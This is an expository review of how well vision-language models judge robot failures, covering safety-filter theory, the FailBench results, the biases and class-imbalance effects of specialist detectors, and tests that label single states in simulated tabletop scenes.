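# Reliability of vision-language models as judges of robot failure

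## What the judge is asked and what a safety filter needs from it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Robotics researchers increasingly use VLMs as judges, giving them pictures from a robot's cameras and a task or rule in words, and asking whether the robot has failed, is in an unsafe state or is about to fail. According to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), engineers use the answers to reward a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) during training, filter training data, rank competing policies and decide when a robot should try again, and they usually treat the answers as ground truth. A more demanding use is to let the answers define what a safety filter must prevent. A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces the dangerous ones.

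Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of water to a tray, and the user has added a rule that it must avoid a wine bottle on the table along the way. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests VLMs on scenes with rules like this one. The robot fails if it disturbs the named object from its initial state, whether by touching, shifting, tilting, toppling or spilling it. This includes disturbances caused by the arm itself, the object in its grip, or something else the arm pushed.

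### Three questions about the same robot

An outcome verdict is a judgment of whether a task succeeded, made from a recording of the finished attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues ask for this kind of verdict, giving the judge the recording and the instruction. The judge can use everything up to the last frame. If the instruction was to put a cup on a tray and the cup is standing on the tray at the end, the verdict is success.

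A state label concerns a single moment. Tabbara and colleagues give the VLM the rule and one observation, which consists of a scene view and a wrist-camera view, and ask whether the current state is a failure.

An early warning is a judgment that a failure is coming, made before it happens. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) study robots that drive among people and obstacles, and their prompt gives the model three possible answers. "Safe" means that the robot has enough free space and need not slow down, stop or swerve. "Potentially unsafe", which they count as the warning, means that nothing is wrong yet but something soon may be if the robot keeps moving. "Unsafe" covers contact, extreme closeness and a collision that the robot can no longer avoid. To be correct, a warning must also come far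 enough ahead of the unsafe event to cover the robot's reaction time, its braking time and a safety margin. A warning that comes long before the event is too early to count as useful.

A judge that answers one of these questions well may not answer another well, because the correct answers can differ. The arm can knock the bottle over and still deliver the cup, which makes the outcome a success and several moments along the way failures. Such cases are common in the 5,000 simulated attempts that Tabbara and colleagues recorded in deliberately risky scenes. Of these attempts, 88.6% contain at least one violation and 26.5% complete the task, so at least 15% do both. An arm can also fail its task without breaking any safety rule, for example by freezing in mid-air until time runs out. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that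 task success alone does not establish safety.

The correct state label and the correct early warning can also differ at the same moment. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. If it yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will fall out whatever the robot does next, though for a moment none has left the bag. At that moment the correct state label is "not a failure", but the correct warning is "yes". A judge might also be good at one task and bad at the other. It might recognise spilled water every time without knowing how fast an arm can swing a full cup before it spills, or warn sensibly whenever the gripper moves fast near the bottle without being able to tell from the picture whether the two are touching.

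The evidence also differs. A finished recording often shows the consequences of a mistake, such as a bottle lying on its side, while the first instant of contact may change only a few pixels. But a brief touch that leaves the bottle standing may be invisible in the final frame. Some failures aren't visible on camera at all. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that applies too much force, which no judge working from images alone can be expected to catch.

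### Counting the two kinds of error

A judge can miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. The following table shows results for a hypothetical judge that labels 1,000 moments from the cup scene, 100 of which are failures.

| | Judge answers "failure" | Judge answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure | 40 | 60 | 100 |
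| True non-failure | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Failure recall is the share of true failures that the judge calls failures, here 40/100 = 0.40. Safe recall is the share of true non-failures that the judge calls non-failures, here 855/900 = 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 0.675. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.895, which makes the judge look much better than it is. A judge that always answered "safe" would have a higher plain accuracy, 0.90, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the score expected from guessing, whatever the share of failures. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy because their sources contain different shares of failures, and a model could score well on plain accuracy by guessing the more common answer.

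Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it treats missed failures and false alarms as equally bad. A judge can score 0.75 by catching every failure but raising an alarm in half of all harmless moments, which would make it frustrating to work with. It can also score 0.75 by never raising a false alarm but missing half the failures, which could let the robot hit the bottle. Tabbara and colleagues therefore report accuracy on failures and on non-failures separately, and they call a tendency to miss failures "the wrong bias for safety filtering".

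False alarms still matter when failures are rare. The invented judge has a safe recall of 0.95, yet 45 of its 85 alarms are false. On a robot that updates its commands 20 times a second, the 1,000 moments would span 50 seconds, with a false alarm nearly every second.

### How a safety filter works

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) describe a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors what the robot is about to do and changes the action when it could lead to a catastrophic failure. This ability to intervene distinguishes a filter from an alarm, which cannot prevent a failure by itself.

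The construction starts with the failure set, which contains the states the robot must never enter. A state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including speeds. The designer encodes the failure set in a margin function l(s), which is negative when state s is inside the set and positive when it is outside, ideally larger the farther the state is from the set. For a rule about collisions, l(s) is usually based on a distance. In the cup scene, it could be the distance between the gripper and the bottle minus a required clearance of 2 cm.

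The margin describes the present only. A robot outside the failure set may be moving too fast to stay outside it, so the filter also needs the safety value function V(s), the worst margin the robot will meet from state s if it acts as safely as it can. Nakamura and colleagues write it as an equation that V must satisfy at every state:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here a is an action and f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes a in state s. The maximum picks the safest available action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. States with V below zero are those from which the robot can no longer avoid failure.

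An example shows the difference between l and V. Suppose the gripper is moving straight at the bottle and can change its speed by at most 1 cm per step at each control step. At 7 cm from the bottle and a speed of 4 cm per step, the margin l is 7 − 2 = +5. If the gripper brakes as hard as possible, it moves to 4 cm, then 2 cm, and stops at 1 cm. The worst margin on that path is 1 − 2 = −1, so V = −1. The gripper hasn't broken a rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. From 10 cm at the same speed, hard braking stops it at 4 cm, so V = +2.

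Now suppose the policy proposes holding its speed at 10 cm. That would put the gripper at 6 cm, still moving at 4 cm per step, and from there even full braking would end in contact with the bottle. The value of the proposed action is −2. The filter that Tabbara and colleagues use allows an action only if its value is at least a small positive threshold, which leaves room for errors in the learned values. Otherwise, the filter replaces the action. The simplest replacement is the safest action available, in this case braking. A filter that intervenes less searches for an acceptable action close to the one the policy proposed.

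### Why the margin has to come from outside

The equation takes l and f as inputs and computes which states lead inevitably to negative margins, but it does not determine what counts as a failure. If l is positive for a table covered in water, V will classify a spill as acceptable, however accurately the rest of the filter predicts the cup's motion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore start with a domain expert who specifies the failure set.

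An expert can write a formula for collisions. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* that safety filters in robotics often cover only hazards of this kind, because they assume explicit constraints on quantities such as positions and angles. But a cup of water above a laptop is dangerous while a dry sponge at the same distance is not, because the danger also depends on what the objects are and what would happen if something went wrong.

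Brunke and colleagues deal with this by asking a language model only for the rule, as a pair such as "laptop, above". Their system then computes the region of space that the gripper must not enter. This works when a spatial region or an angle can represent the danger. It is harder to see what formula would distinguish a spilled liquid from a wet-looking tabletop, or an unstable stack from one that merely leans. Tabbara and colleagues give such cases, along with objects that the robot topples indirectly, as the reason to consider VLMs. A person can recognise these failures in a picture, and a VLM accepts a picture and a rule in ordinary language.

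The most direct method is to ask the VLM whether the current state breaks the rule, then set the margin to a negative constant if the answer is yes and a positive constant if it is no. Another method is to use the VLM's answers as labels to train a smaller model that computes the margin. This suits latent safety filters, which do the safety calculation inside a learned model of the world.

### What the filter needs from the judge

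The state label is the question that matches the margin function. An outcome verdict gives one answer for a whole recording and doesn't identify which states were failures. An early warning looks ahead, as V does, but usually under a different assumption about how the robot will act. Farooq and colleagues ask the judge what may happen if the robot continues moving, whereas V describes what will happen if the robot does its best to stay safe. A gripper heading for the bottle with plenty of room to brake therefore deserves a warning even though its V is positive. Using warnings as margins would make the filter avoid states that deserve a warning, including many that are recoverable.

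The judge has to get the sign of the margin right, since the sign alone defines the failure set. Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms, because nothing makes the filter steer away from a state that the judge has called safe. The harm depends on the pattern of misses. Spilled water stays spilled, so if the judge misses it in one frame and detects it in the next, the minimum in the equation still picks up a negative margin. But if the judge never recognises water on a pale tabletop, the filter doesn't treat any such spill as a failure. The same happens with brief contacts that the judge overlooks, because there is no later frame in which to detect them.

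If the judge wrongly labels one state on a harmless path as a failure, every state that cannot avoid passing through it also gets a negative value, and the filter may then block a safe route. The judge must therefore be consistent between similar frames. Two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart, with the cup a few millimetres farther along, should normally get nearly the same margin unless the robot has crossed into failure between them.

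Near the boundary, the filter also benefits from graded values. If the gripper is at 14 cm, again moving at 4 cm per step, the worst margin it will meet is +6 if it brakes now and +2 if it holds its speed for one more step. With a judge that only answers yes or no, and margins of +1 and −1, both actions score +1 and the filter cannot tell that braking now is safer. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem and concludes that a filter which adjusts actions smoothly needs a margin that changes smoothly. Yes-or-no labels can be enough, in principle, for a filter that switches to a safe action only at the last moment. Even then, as Hsu and colleagues point out, a continuous margin gives a learning algorithm more information, because it can learn from near-failures without having to fail. Graded labels are scarce, however,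 because people find it far easier to say whether a picture shows a failure than to say how close it is to one.

Finally, the judge has to answer in time. The robots that Tabbara and colleagues simulate run at 20 control steps per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for everything the filter does in a step. This limit applies to a judge that supplies the margin while the robot moves, but not to one that labels training data in advance. In the braking example, at 10 cm from the bottle, a delay of just one step at constant speed takes V from +2 to −2.

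## Judging whether a finished attempt succeeded

Testing an outcome verdict takes only one label per recording, so it is less work than testing a state label or an early warning. Even so, developers have mostly tested their judges on data from the same collection they used to build them, and a judge that does well on that data may do badly on another laboratory's robot.

### A short history: 2023 and 2024

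Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as a yes-or-no question about a short video clip. They took Flamingo, a general-purpose VLM, and fine-tuned it on examples of the task. In a simulated house, the fine-tuned model reached a balanced accuracy of 83.4% on new recordings of familiar tasks, but only 59.3% on tasks that were not in its training data. A detector designed for that house scored 49.9% on the unfamiliar tasks. Du and colleagues claimed that a VLM copes better than such purpose-built detectors with new instructions and new scenes. But Flamingo performed at about chance level without fine-tuning, and they concluded that a robust detector still needs enough training data from its own domain.

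Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, created failures in a simulator. Their program made successful demonstrations fail in one of seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, letting the object slip or turning the wrist to the wrong angle. It produced about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. The model they fine-tuned on these examples, also called AHA, predicts whether a step succeeded and generates a text explanation of what went wrong.

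Duan and colleagues claimed that AHA generalises to real robots, other simulators and new tasks. It answered yes-or-no questions correctly 70.2% of the time on new tasks in the same simulator, 100% in a second simulator and 64.3% on RoboFail, a set of recordings from a real robot. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 61.1%, 97.1% and 57.1% on the same tests after seeing five worked examples. The test sets probably contained mostly failures, though, and a model that always answers "failed" scores 100% on a set of failures alone. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the model AHA was built on, scored 0% on RoboFail, which is almost impossible by guessing on a balanced set, although another possible cause is that the scoring program couldn't read its answers.

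### What FailBench contains

Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to test how judges perform on data from many sources. It contains 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real and two simulated. They screened about 30 collections and kept those that recorded complete manipulation tasks, came with outcome labels and added a robot, task type or failure type that the benchmark lacked. All the robots are arms with two-fingered grippers working at a table.

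The benchmark has 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. The failures arose in different ways:

| Origin | Failures | How they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | 848 | A policy or a human operator failed while trying to do the task |
| Planned | 168 | A person or a script made the mistake on purpose |
| Synthetic | 100 | Researchers altered successful recordings, or derived failures from quality scores |
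| Undocumented | 60 | The source doesn't say how it assigned its labels |

The origin of a failure matters because a manufactured failure can carry traces of how it was made. A judge may learn to recognise those traces and still miss the failures that robots produce on their own.

The labels come from the original data providers, who followed different rules. In one large collection, the operator rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and Navasardyan and colleagues count ratings of 0 and 1 as failures. In the simulated sources, the simulator checks whether the goal condition holds. For BotFails, a set of kitchen-style tasks with staged mistakes, they count a recording as a failure if the source marks any frame as anomalous. A robot that knocked something over, put it right and finished the task would therefore count as a failure. This rule is closer to labelling the state at each moment than to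 judging the outcome, so a judge that answers the question literally may be marked wrong.

They also left out many in-between cases, such as attempts that an operator called "suboptimal" and clips that one source labelled as partial progress. A working robot will produce such cases, so a judge may do worse in use than on FailBench. Finally, they inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

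The panel of 13 judges consists of six general-purpose VLMs, two VLMs trained for general robot work, and five specialist detectors, which are VLMs fine-tuned to detect robot failures. Each judge received the recording as video or as 32 evenly spaced frames, except that two of the sources supply only pictures of the start and end. Each judge also received its developers' prompt where one existed.

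### The scores

The table gives balanced accuracy for the eight non-specialist judges. The mean covers the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, and each source counts equally.

| Model | Mean | Easiest source (RoboFAC) | Hardest source (contact-rich assembly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
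| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The specialists' means range from 0.50 to 0.63. Gemini 3 Flash has the best mean, but its lead over Gemma is uncertain. When Navasardyan and colleagues pool all the attempts instead of averaging over sources, Gemma scores 0.76 and Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.74. In a later run with settings chosen for repeatability, the two means were 0.773 and 0.768.

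A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 still introduces many errors when its verdicts are treated as ground truth. Suppose a judge has a failure recall of 0.70 and a safe recall of 0.84, which average 0.77, and a policy succeeds in half of 1,000 attempts. The judge accepts 420 of the successes and 150 of the failures, so 26% of the recordings it accepts as good training data are failures. If a second policy succeeds in 60% of its attempts, the success rates based on the judge's verdicts are 57.0% for the first policy and 62.4% for the second, so a true difference of 10 points measures as about 5.

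The mean also hides variation between sources. Gemini 3 Flash ranges from 0.60 to 0.90. No judge in the main evaluation exceeds 0.60 on contact-rich assembly, where an operator fits parts into a standard test board with a remote-controlled arm, though Gemma reached 0.61 in the later run. These scores are rough because the assembly source has only 64 failures and 60 successes, so sampling error alone could move a score of 0.60 by about 0.09 either way. Even so, the whole panel averages 0.52 there, barely better than guessing. Scores are also low on a collection that covers 15 kinds of manipulation skill, at 0.60 for Gemini and 0.71 for Gemma.

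### Why contact is harder to judge than movement

The RoboFAC recordings show tasks such as placing a cube in a box. If the gripper misses the cube, the cube ends up in the wrong place, and every later frame shows it there. In an assembly recording, the part often ends up close to the right place even when the attempt fails. A peg that stops just short of its seat looks almost the same as a seated one. The difference may cover only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace, and the gripper may hide it. How easy a failure is to judge therefore depends less on its cause than on whether it leaves a visible result. A bad grasp, for example, is a failure of contact, but it is easy to judge if the object visibly stays behind.

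Navasardyan and colleagues based this explanation on a manual review of errors. They followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and mostly studied Gemma's, and they warn that the findings have no statistical support. The sources share no classification of failures, so nobody could count how often judges miss each type. The comparison between RoboFAC and assembly is also confounded, because people staged the RoboFAC failures, while the assembly failures were unplanned. A judge might also need to know the particular test board. Four of the sources recorded force or sound, but the judges received only images and text, so the benchmark cannot show whether those signals would help.

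In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in their own specialist detector when they counted its errors. The detector often mistook an object in the wrong place or state for a success.

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a missed grasp is fairly easy to see, and that it is harder to spot when a robot does something sensible but not what the instruction asked, such as turning a block right instead of left. Navasardyan and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges mostly notice when the robot handles the wrong object. Both may be right, because a single frame can reveal a wrong object, while the judge has to follow the movement across frames to detect a wrong direction.

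### Leaning towards success

When the evidence is unclear, Gemma tends to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read its reasoning traces, the text it writes before its answer, and found that it often identifies the doubtful point and then ignores it. The trace for one failed stacking task includes the question of whether there is any reason to believe the attempt failed, followed by the answer no. In another recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty, but the trace describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma also judged that a bolt was inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

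These examples come from one model, and the only thing the researchers counted in the traces was their length. Traces averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so too little reasoning on the hard cases doesn't explain the errors. Long reasoning may not cause them either, because a difficult recording could produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. Pacaud and colleagues trained a detector on written reasoning and found that its accuracy at judging robot actions was 0.83 whether it wrote out its reasoning at test time or answered directly.

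Some judges are instead biased toward reporting failure. Two of the specialists in the panel, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, classify almost every attempt as a failure. In a simulated test by Grislain and colleagues, GPT-4o, using footage from one camera, classified as successful only 25% of the attempts that matched the instruction. This reading assumes that the reported recall refers to successes, as their definitions imply. Anyone who uses a judge has to measure the direction of its bias on their own recordings.

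### Failures during long household tasks

*FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger count of missed failures. It simulates a household agent on tasks such as putting groceries in the fridge and inserts three kinds of failure, in which the agent drops an object, fails to grasp it or looks for it in the wrong place. The judge receives the goal, the actions so far and four pictures from the latest part of the task, and has to detect whether anything unexpected has happened. This differs from judging the outcome because the task may still be going on. Half the test cases contain a failure, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

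| Model | Accuracy | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 70.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 51.3% | 0.93 |

Most of the models miss far more failures than they catch. Llama is an exception only because it reports a failure in nearly every case. The pictures help, since GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 54.2% without them, but they are probably not the only source of difficulty. When Song and colleagues gave language models a written description of the simulator's state instead of pictures, the best model reached only 73.9%. The question itself may also be hard, because an agent that walks into the wrong room hasn't visibly done anything unusual.

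The most recent general-purpose models in these two tests are Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Developers have released newer ones since, so current VLMs may be able to beat 0.77, the best score in one panel. On FAER, Gemini 3 Flash scored almost 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But newer models aren't always better judges, since the much older GPT-4o does just as well as Gemini 3 Flash there.

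### Asking several judges

A majority vote can correct mistakes that most of the judges don't share, but it helped only slightly when Navasardyan and colleagues tested it. They measured the overlap between each pair of judges as the number of attempts both got wrong, divided by the number at least one got wrong. The average overlap was 0.28, and all three of the strongest judges were wrong on only 134 of the 2,197 attempts. A majority vote of those three scored 0.78, at about three times the cost of the best one alone, which scored 0.76 in the same comparison. On contact-rich assembly the vote scored 0.55, lower than Gemini 3 Flash scored alone in the main evaluation.

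The gain is small because the judges tend to be wrong on the same recordings, and when two of the three are wrong, so is the majority vote. The overlap of 0.28 is higher than independent mistakes would produce. For Gemini and Gemma, independent mistakes would give an overlap of about 0.14, but the actual figure is 0.27. Three independent judges that were right 77%, 75% and 69% of the time would reach 83% by majority vote.

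A user who worries mostly about missed failures could instead report a failure whenever any judge does. This catches at least as many failures as the best judge alone, but it also includes the false alarms of all three. The FailBench experiment tested only the majority vote.

### Why specialists look better in their own papers

Published accuracies for specialist detectors are often 80% or more. Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian on failures they created by perturbing simulated demonstrations and by pairing real recordings with altered instructions. Grislain and colleagues similarly trained I-FailSense on successful demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 9,440 failed and 1,282 successful attempts, and a model trained on the simulated part. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*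 (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents ViFailback-8B, which also guides the robot's corrections with words and visual symbols. The table compares the detectors' published results with their balanced accuracy on FailBench. The last column is for the base model, the general-purpose VLM that the developers fine-tuned.

| Specialist | Published result on its own data | FailBench mean | Base model's FailBench mean |
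|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.83 and 0.85 accuracy | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| I-FailSense | 0.91 accuracy | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| ViFailback-8B | 93.7 and 72.6 out of 100 (easier and harder version) | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.806 accuracy | 0.514 | 0.555 |

All four score below their base models, as does the fifth specialist, RoboReward-8B. The differences for Guardian and I-FailSense are too small to mean anything, but fine-tuning probably harmed the other three. The comparison shows no general improvement from fine-tuning in any of the five cases.

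RoboFAC-7B shows how a published score can mislead without containing any mistake. FailBench includes 30 failures and 30 successes from RoboFAC's own real-robot recordings. The model called all 30 failures failures, but it also called 28 of the 30 successes failures. Its failure recall is 1.000, its safe recall is 2/30 = 0.067, and its balanced accuracy is 0.533. The published test had 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same recalls, the plain accuracy on that mix would be

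(960/1204) × 1.000 + (244/1204) × 0.067 = 0.811,

which is very close to the published 0.806. A program that answered "failure" every time, without looking at the recording, would score 0.797. Thirty successes are a small sample for estimating safe recall, but this hardly affects the result, because successes make up only a fifth of the published test.

ViFailback's published test is similarly imbalanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Always answering "failure" would score 0.890 on it, and the base model's published score is 0.900. Navasardyan and colleagues could not repeat the full calculation for ViFailback, because FailBench contains none of its recordings.

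Class balance doesn't explain Guardian's results, since Pacaud and colleagues used balanced sets. Guardian does well on two of FailBench's thirteen sources. It scores 0.85 to its base model's 0.56 on altered recordings of the kind it was trained on, and 0.74 to 0.58 on recordings of a real robot arm in its developers' laboratory. On the other eleven sources, it scores lower than the base model, 0.596 to 0.639. The two good sources are also the only ones that supply just a start and an end picture, the format Guardian was trained on. Its weakness elsewhere may therefore come partly from the unfamiliar input format as well as from unfamiliar robots.

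Grislain and colleagues' model, I-FailSense, caught 89% of the failures in a test set they rebuilt using the published AHA procedure. The set contained 400 failures and no successes, so this figure is failure recall and doesn't measure false alarms. On real recordings, I-FailSense reached an accuracy of 0.74 after further training on similar data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, reached 0.75 without that training.

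There is still a good case for specialists. Guardian and I-FailSense clearly beat their base models on the data their developers designed them for, and someone with one robot and a fixed set of tasks may not need a judge that works anywhere else. Some specialists also do more than detect failures. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models detect failures in real recordings slightly better than RoboFAC does. But with RoboFAC's advice on how to correct mistakes, a real robot completed 61.25% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with 56.25% with advice from GPT-4o and 47.5% with none. The advice came at a fixed point in each attempt, so the result did not depend on the model noticing a failure.

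ARMOR, a detector that was not in the FailBench panel, may have the best published results. Qi, Wang and colleagues trained it on many yes-or-no labels and fewer written explanations (*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, 2026). ARMOR revises its verdict and explanation over several rounds and returns the version it is most confident in. Its detection accuracy is 0.917 and 0.990 on two simulated datasets, and 0.733 and 0.725 on two datasets from real warehouses. Its base model scores between 0.376 and 0.548 on the same four datasets.

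The warehouse scores are probably more informative than the simulated ones. LLaVA-NeXT, another model in the same comparison, scores 0.500 on both warehouse sets but 0.067 and 0.010 on the simulated sets. A model that nearly always answered "success" would get these scores if the warehouse sets were balanced and the simulated sets were almost all failures. In that case, ARMOR's 0.990 mostly measures the share of failures it catches. ARMOR also had training data from each of the four settings, so its performance on an unfamiliar robot is still unknown.

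### Building a test set

The most informative test of a judge for a particular robot uses recordings of that robot, made with the same cameras and policy as in the intended use. The failures should be unstaged. Staged failures can fill gaps where a dangerous kind of failure is rare, but their scores should be reported separately. Swapped instructions and edited images are riskier. For example, some of Guardian's training failures are recordings whose final image is a copy of the first, and a model can learn to spot the copy without learning anything about robots.

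Before anyone labels the recordings, the tester should write down what counts as success, including how to label an attempt in which the robot makes a mistake and recovers. At least two people should then label each recording independently. In the simulated house that Du and colleagues used, human raters reached a balanced accuracy of only about 88% because they disagreed with each other, and it makes little sense to expect a judge to be more accurate than the labels allow. The tester should keep borderline attempts in the set as a separate group. When success depends on contact, the labeller may need better evidence than the judge gets, such as a force reading or a close look at the part after the attempt.

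A test set should contain similar numbers of successes and failures from the same tasks and scenes. For one of its sources, FailBench takes one success and one failure from each of 50 matched scenes, so a judge cannot score well by learning that attempts in a certain kitchen usually fail. With 100 successes and 100 failures, a balanced accuracy near 0.77 is uncertain by about plus or minus six points, and the recall for each class by about eight. A sample of that size is enough to detect a judge that always answers "failure", but not to choose between two judges that differ by two points.

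The tester should report failure recall and safe recall separately for each kind of evidence, such as which object moved, where it ended up and whether two parts are in contact. The calculation for RoboFAC can then be used to estimate accuracy at the robot's real failure rate from the two recalls. The tester should also compare a specialist model with its own base model, using the same pictures and prompt, on tasks and scenes that were not in the specialist's training data. If the base model does equally well, there is no reason to prefer the specialist for detection.

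## Labelling a single moment as safe or failed

A safety filter needs labels that mark individual states as safe or failed, rather than verdicts on outcomes. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven VLMs on this labelling, and their study provides the most direct evidence on whether a VLM can define a failure set.

### The eleven-model test

The scenes come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Tabbara and colleagues modified them so that a black book, a milk carton and a wine bottle often stood near the arm's likely path. The robot had to put a bowl or a grocery item in a basket, on a plate or on top of a drawer. Its policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into actions. The researchers gave the policy the task but no rule about what to avoid, and they added no random errors, so the collisions came from its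 ordinary behaviour.

They drew 250 failure frames and 250 non-failure frames from these recordings and took the labels from the simulator's logs. A frame counts as a failure if the arm, an object it holds or an object it pushes is touching a named obstacle at that moment, or if a named obstacle has toppled. Each VLM received the rule, the third-person and wrist camera views, and a list of what counts as a violation, and had to answer "failure" or "not failure".

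| Model | Failure recall | Safe recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.528 | 0.912 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.332 | 0.948 | 0.640 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 0.856 | 0.356 | 0.606 |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 0.092 | 0.980 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.300 | 0.748 | 0.524 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 0.016 | 1.000 | 0.508 |
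| Cosmos v2-8b | 0.012 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about a robot's surroundings, caught 141 of the 250 failures and raised 12 false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 132 and raised 22. With 250 failures, a recall near 0.55 is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so the gap between these two models is too small to show which catches more failures. GPT-5.4-mini caught 138 but raised 56 false alarms.

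Five models almost never report a failure. Cosmos v3 Super and Qwen3-VL-8B reported none in 500 frames, and RoboBrain2.5-8B reported four. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B was among the better judges of finished attempts in FailBench.

RoboBrain2.0-32B has the opposite bias. It caught 214 failures, far more than any other model, but it also flagged 161 of the 250 harmless frames. Farooq and colleagues concluded from their navigation tests that the best choice of model depends on the safety objective, not just classification performance. Someone who worries only about missed failures might therefore pick RoboBrain2.0-32B, but a filter built on its labels would probably treat most of the table as forbidden.

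### How much of the problem is the question

The rule forbids disturbing the named object from its initial state, but a single picture doesn't show that state. A milk carton that the arm has pushed five centimetres and left standing looks the same as one that started there. If such frames counted as failures, even a perfect observer would miss some of them.

The scoring mostly avoids this difficulty. The simulator labels depend on contact or toppling at that moment, so the label returns to non-failure once the arm stops touching the carton. The prompt, however, counts visible displacement as a violation even after the robot moves away. A model that detected the displaced carton and followed the prompt would therefore be scored as raising a false alarm. This mismatch may lower safe recall a little, but it can't explain why ER 1.6 missed 109 failures.

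Hidden contact is a better explanation. In the third-person view, the arm can overlap the bottle whether it is touching the bottle or several centimetres in front of it, and the wrist camera shows little of the arm. Tabbara and colleagues name this ambiguity as the main reason for their learned filter's failures in tasks where it had to avoid obstacles. Their filter uses the same two kinds of view.

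The effect on the VLM scores depends on how many of the 250 failure frames show this kind of contact, and the published results don't separate contact from toppling. If 30% of the failures were invisible in both views, a judge that never guessed could reach a failure recall of at most 0.70, and ER 1.6 would have caught about 81% of the visible failures. If all the failures were visible, ER 1.6 missed 44% of what a careful person would have caught.

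Some of the errors are certainly due to the models themselves. A wine bottle lying on its side is normally easy to see, yet two models reported no failures at all. Tabbara and colleagues also asked each model two simple questions: which object the gripper was holding, if any, and which object was closest to it. ER 1.6 answered 74.2% and 73.0% correctly, GPT-5.5 answered 46.0% and 52.2% correctly, and none of the other nine exceeded 52% on either question. A model that can't identify the held object will have trouble applying a rule that also covers that object. The connection is loose, however. GPT-5.5 identified the held object less than half the time and still labelled 72% of the frames correctly, perhaps because a toppled bottle is a failure whatever the gripper holds.

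A fairly cheap way to separate the two causes would be to have people label the same 500 frames from the same two views, scoring contact and toppling separately. If people also miss many of the contacts, a better VLM won't help much, and the robot needs another camera or a touch sensor.

### Comparing two pictures

A judge that can't locate the boundary of the failure set might still identify the safer of two states, and a learning algorithm can use such rankings. Tabbara and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of pictures. Half the pairs contained one failure and one non-failure. A quarter contained two harmless states, and the state with the gripper farther from the obstacle counted as safer. The remaining quarter contained two failures, and contact counted as less severe than toppling.

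GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 65.2% of pairs and ER 1.6 in 57.8%, while guessing would give about 50%. Five models scored 50.0%, about what a model would get by always choosing the picture in the same position.

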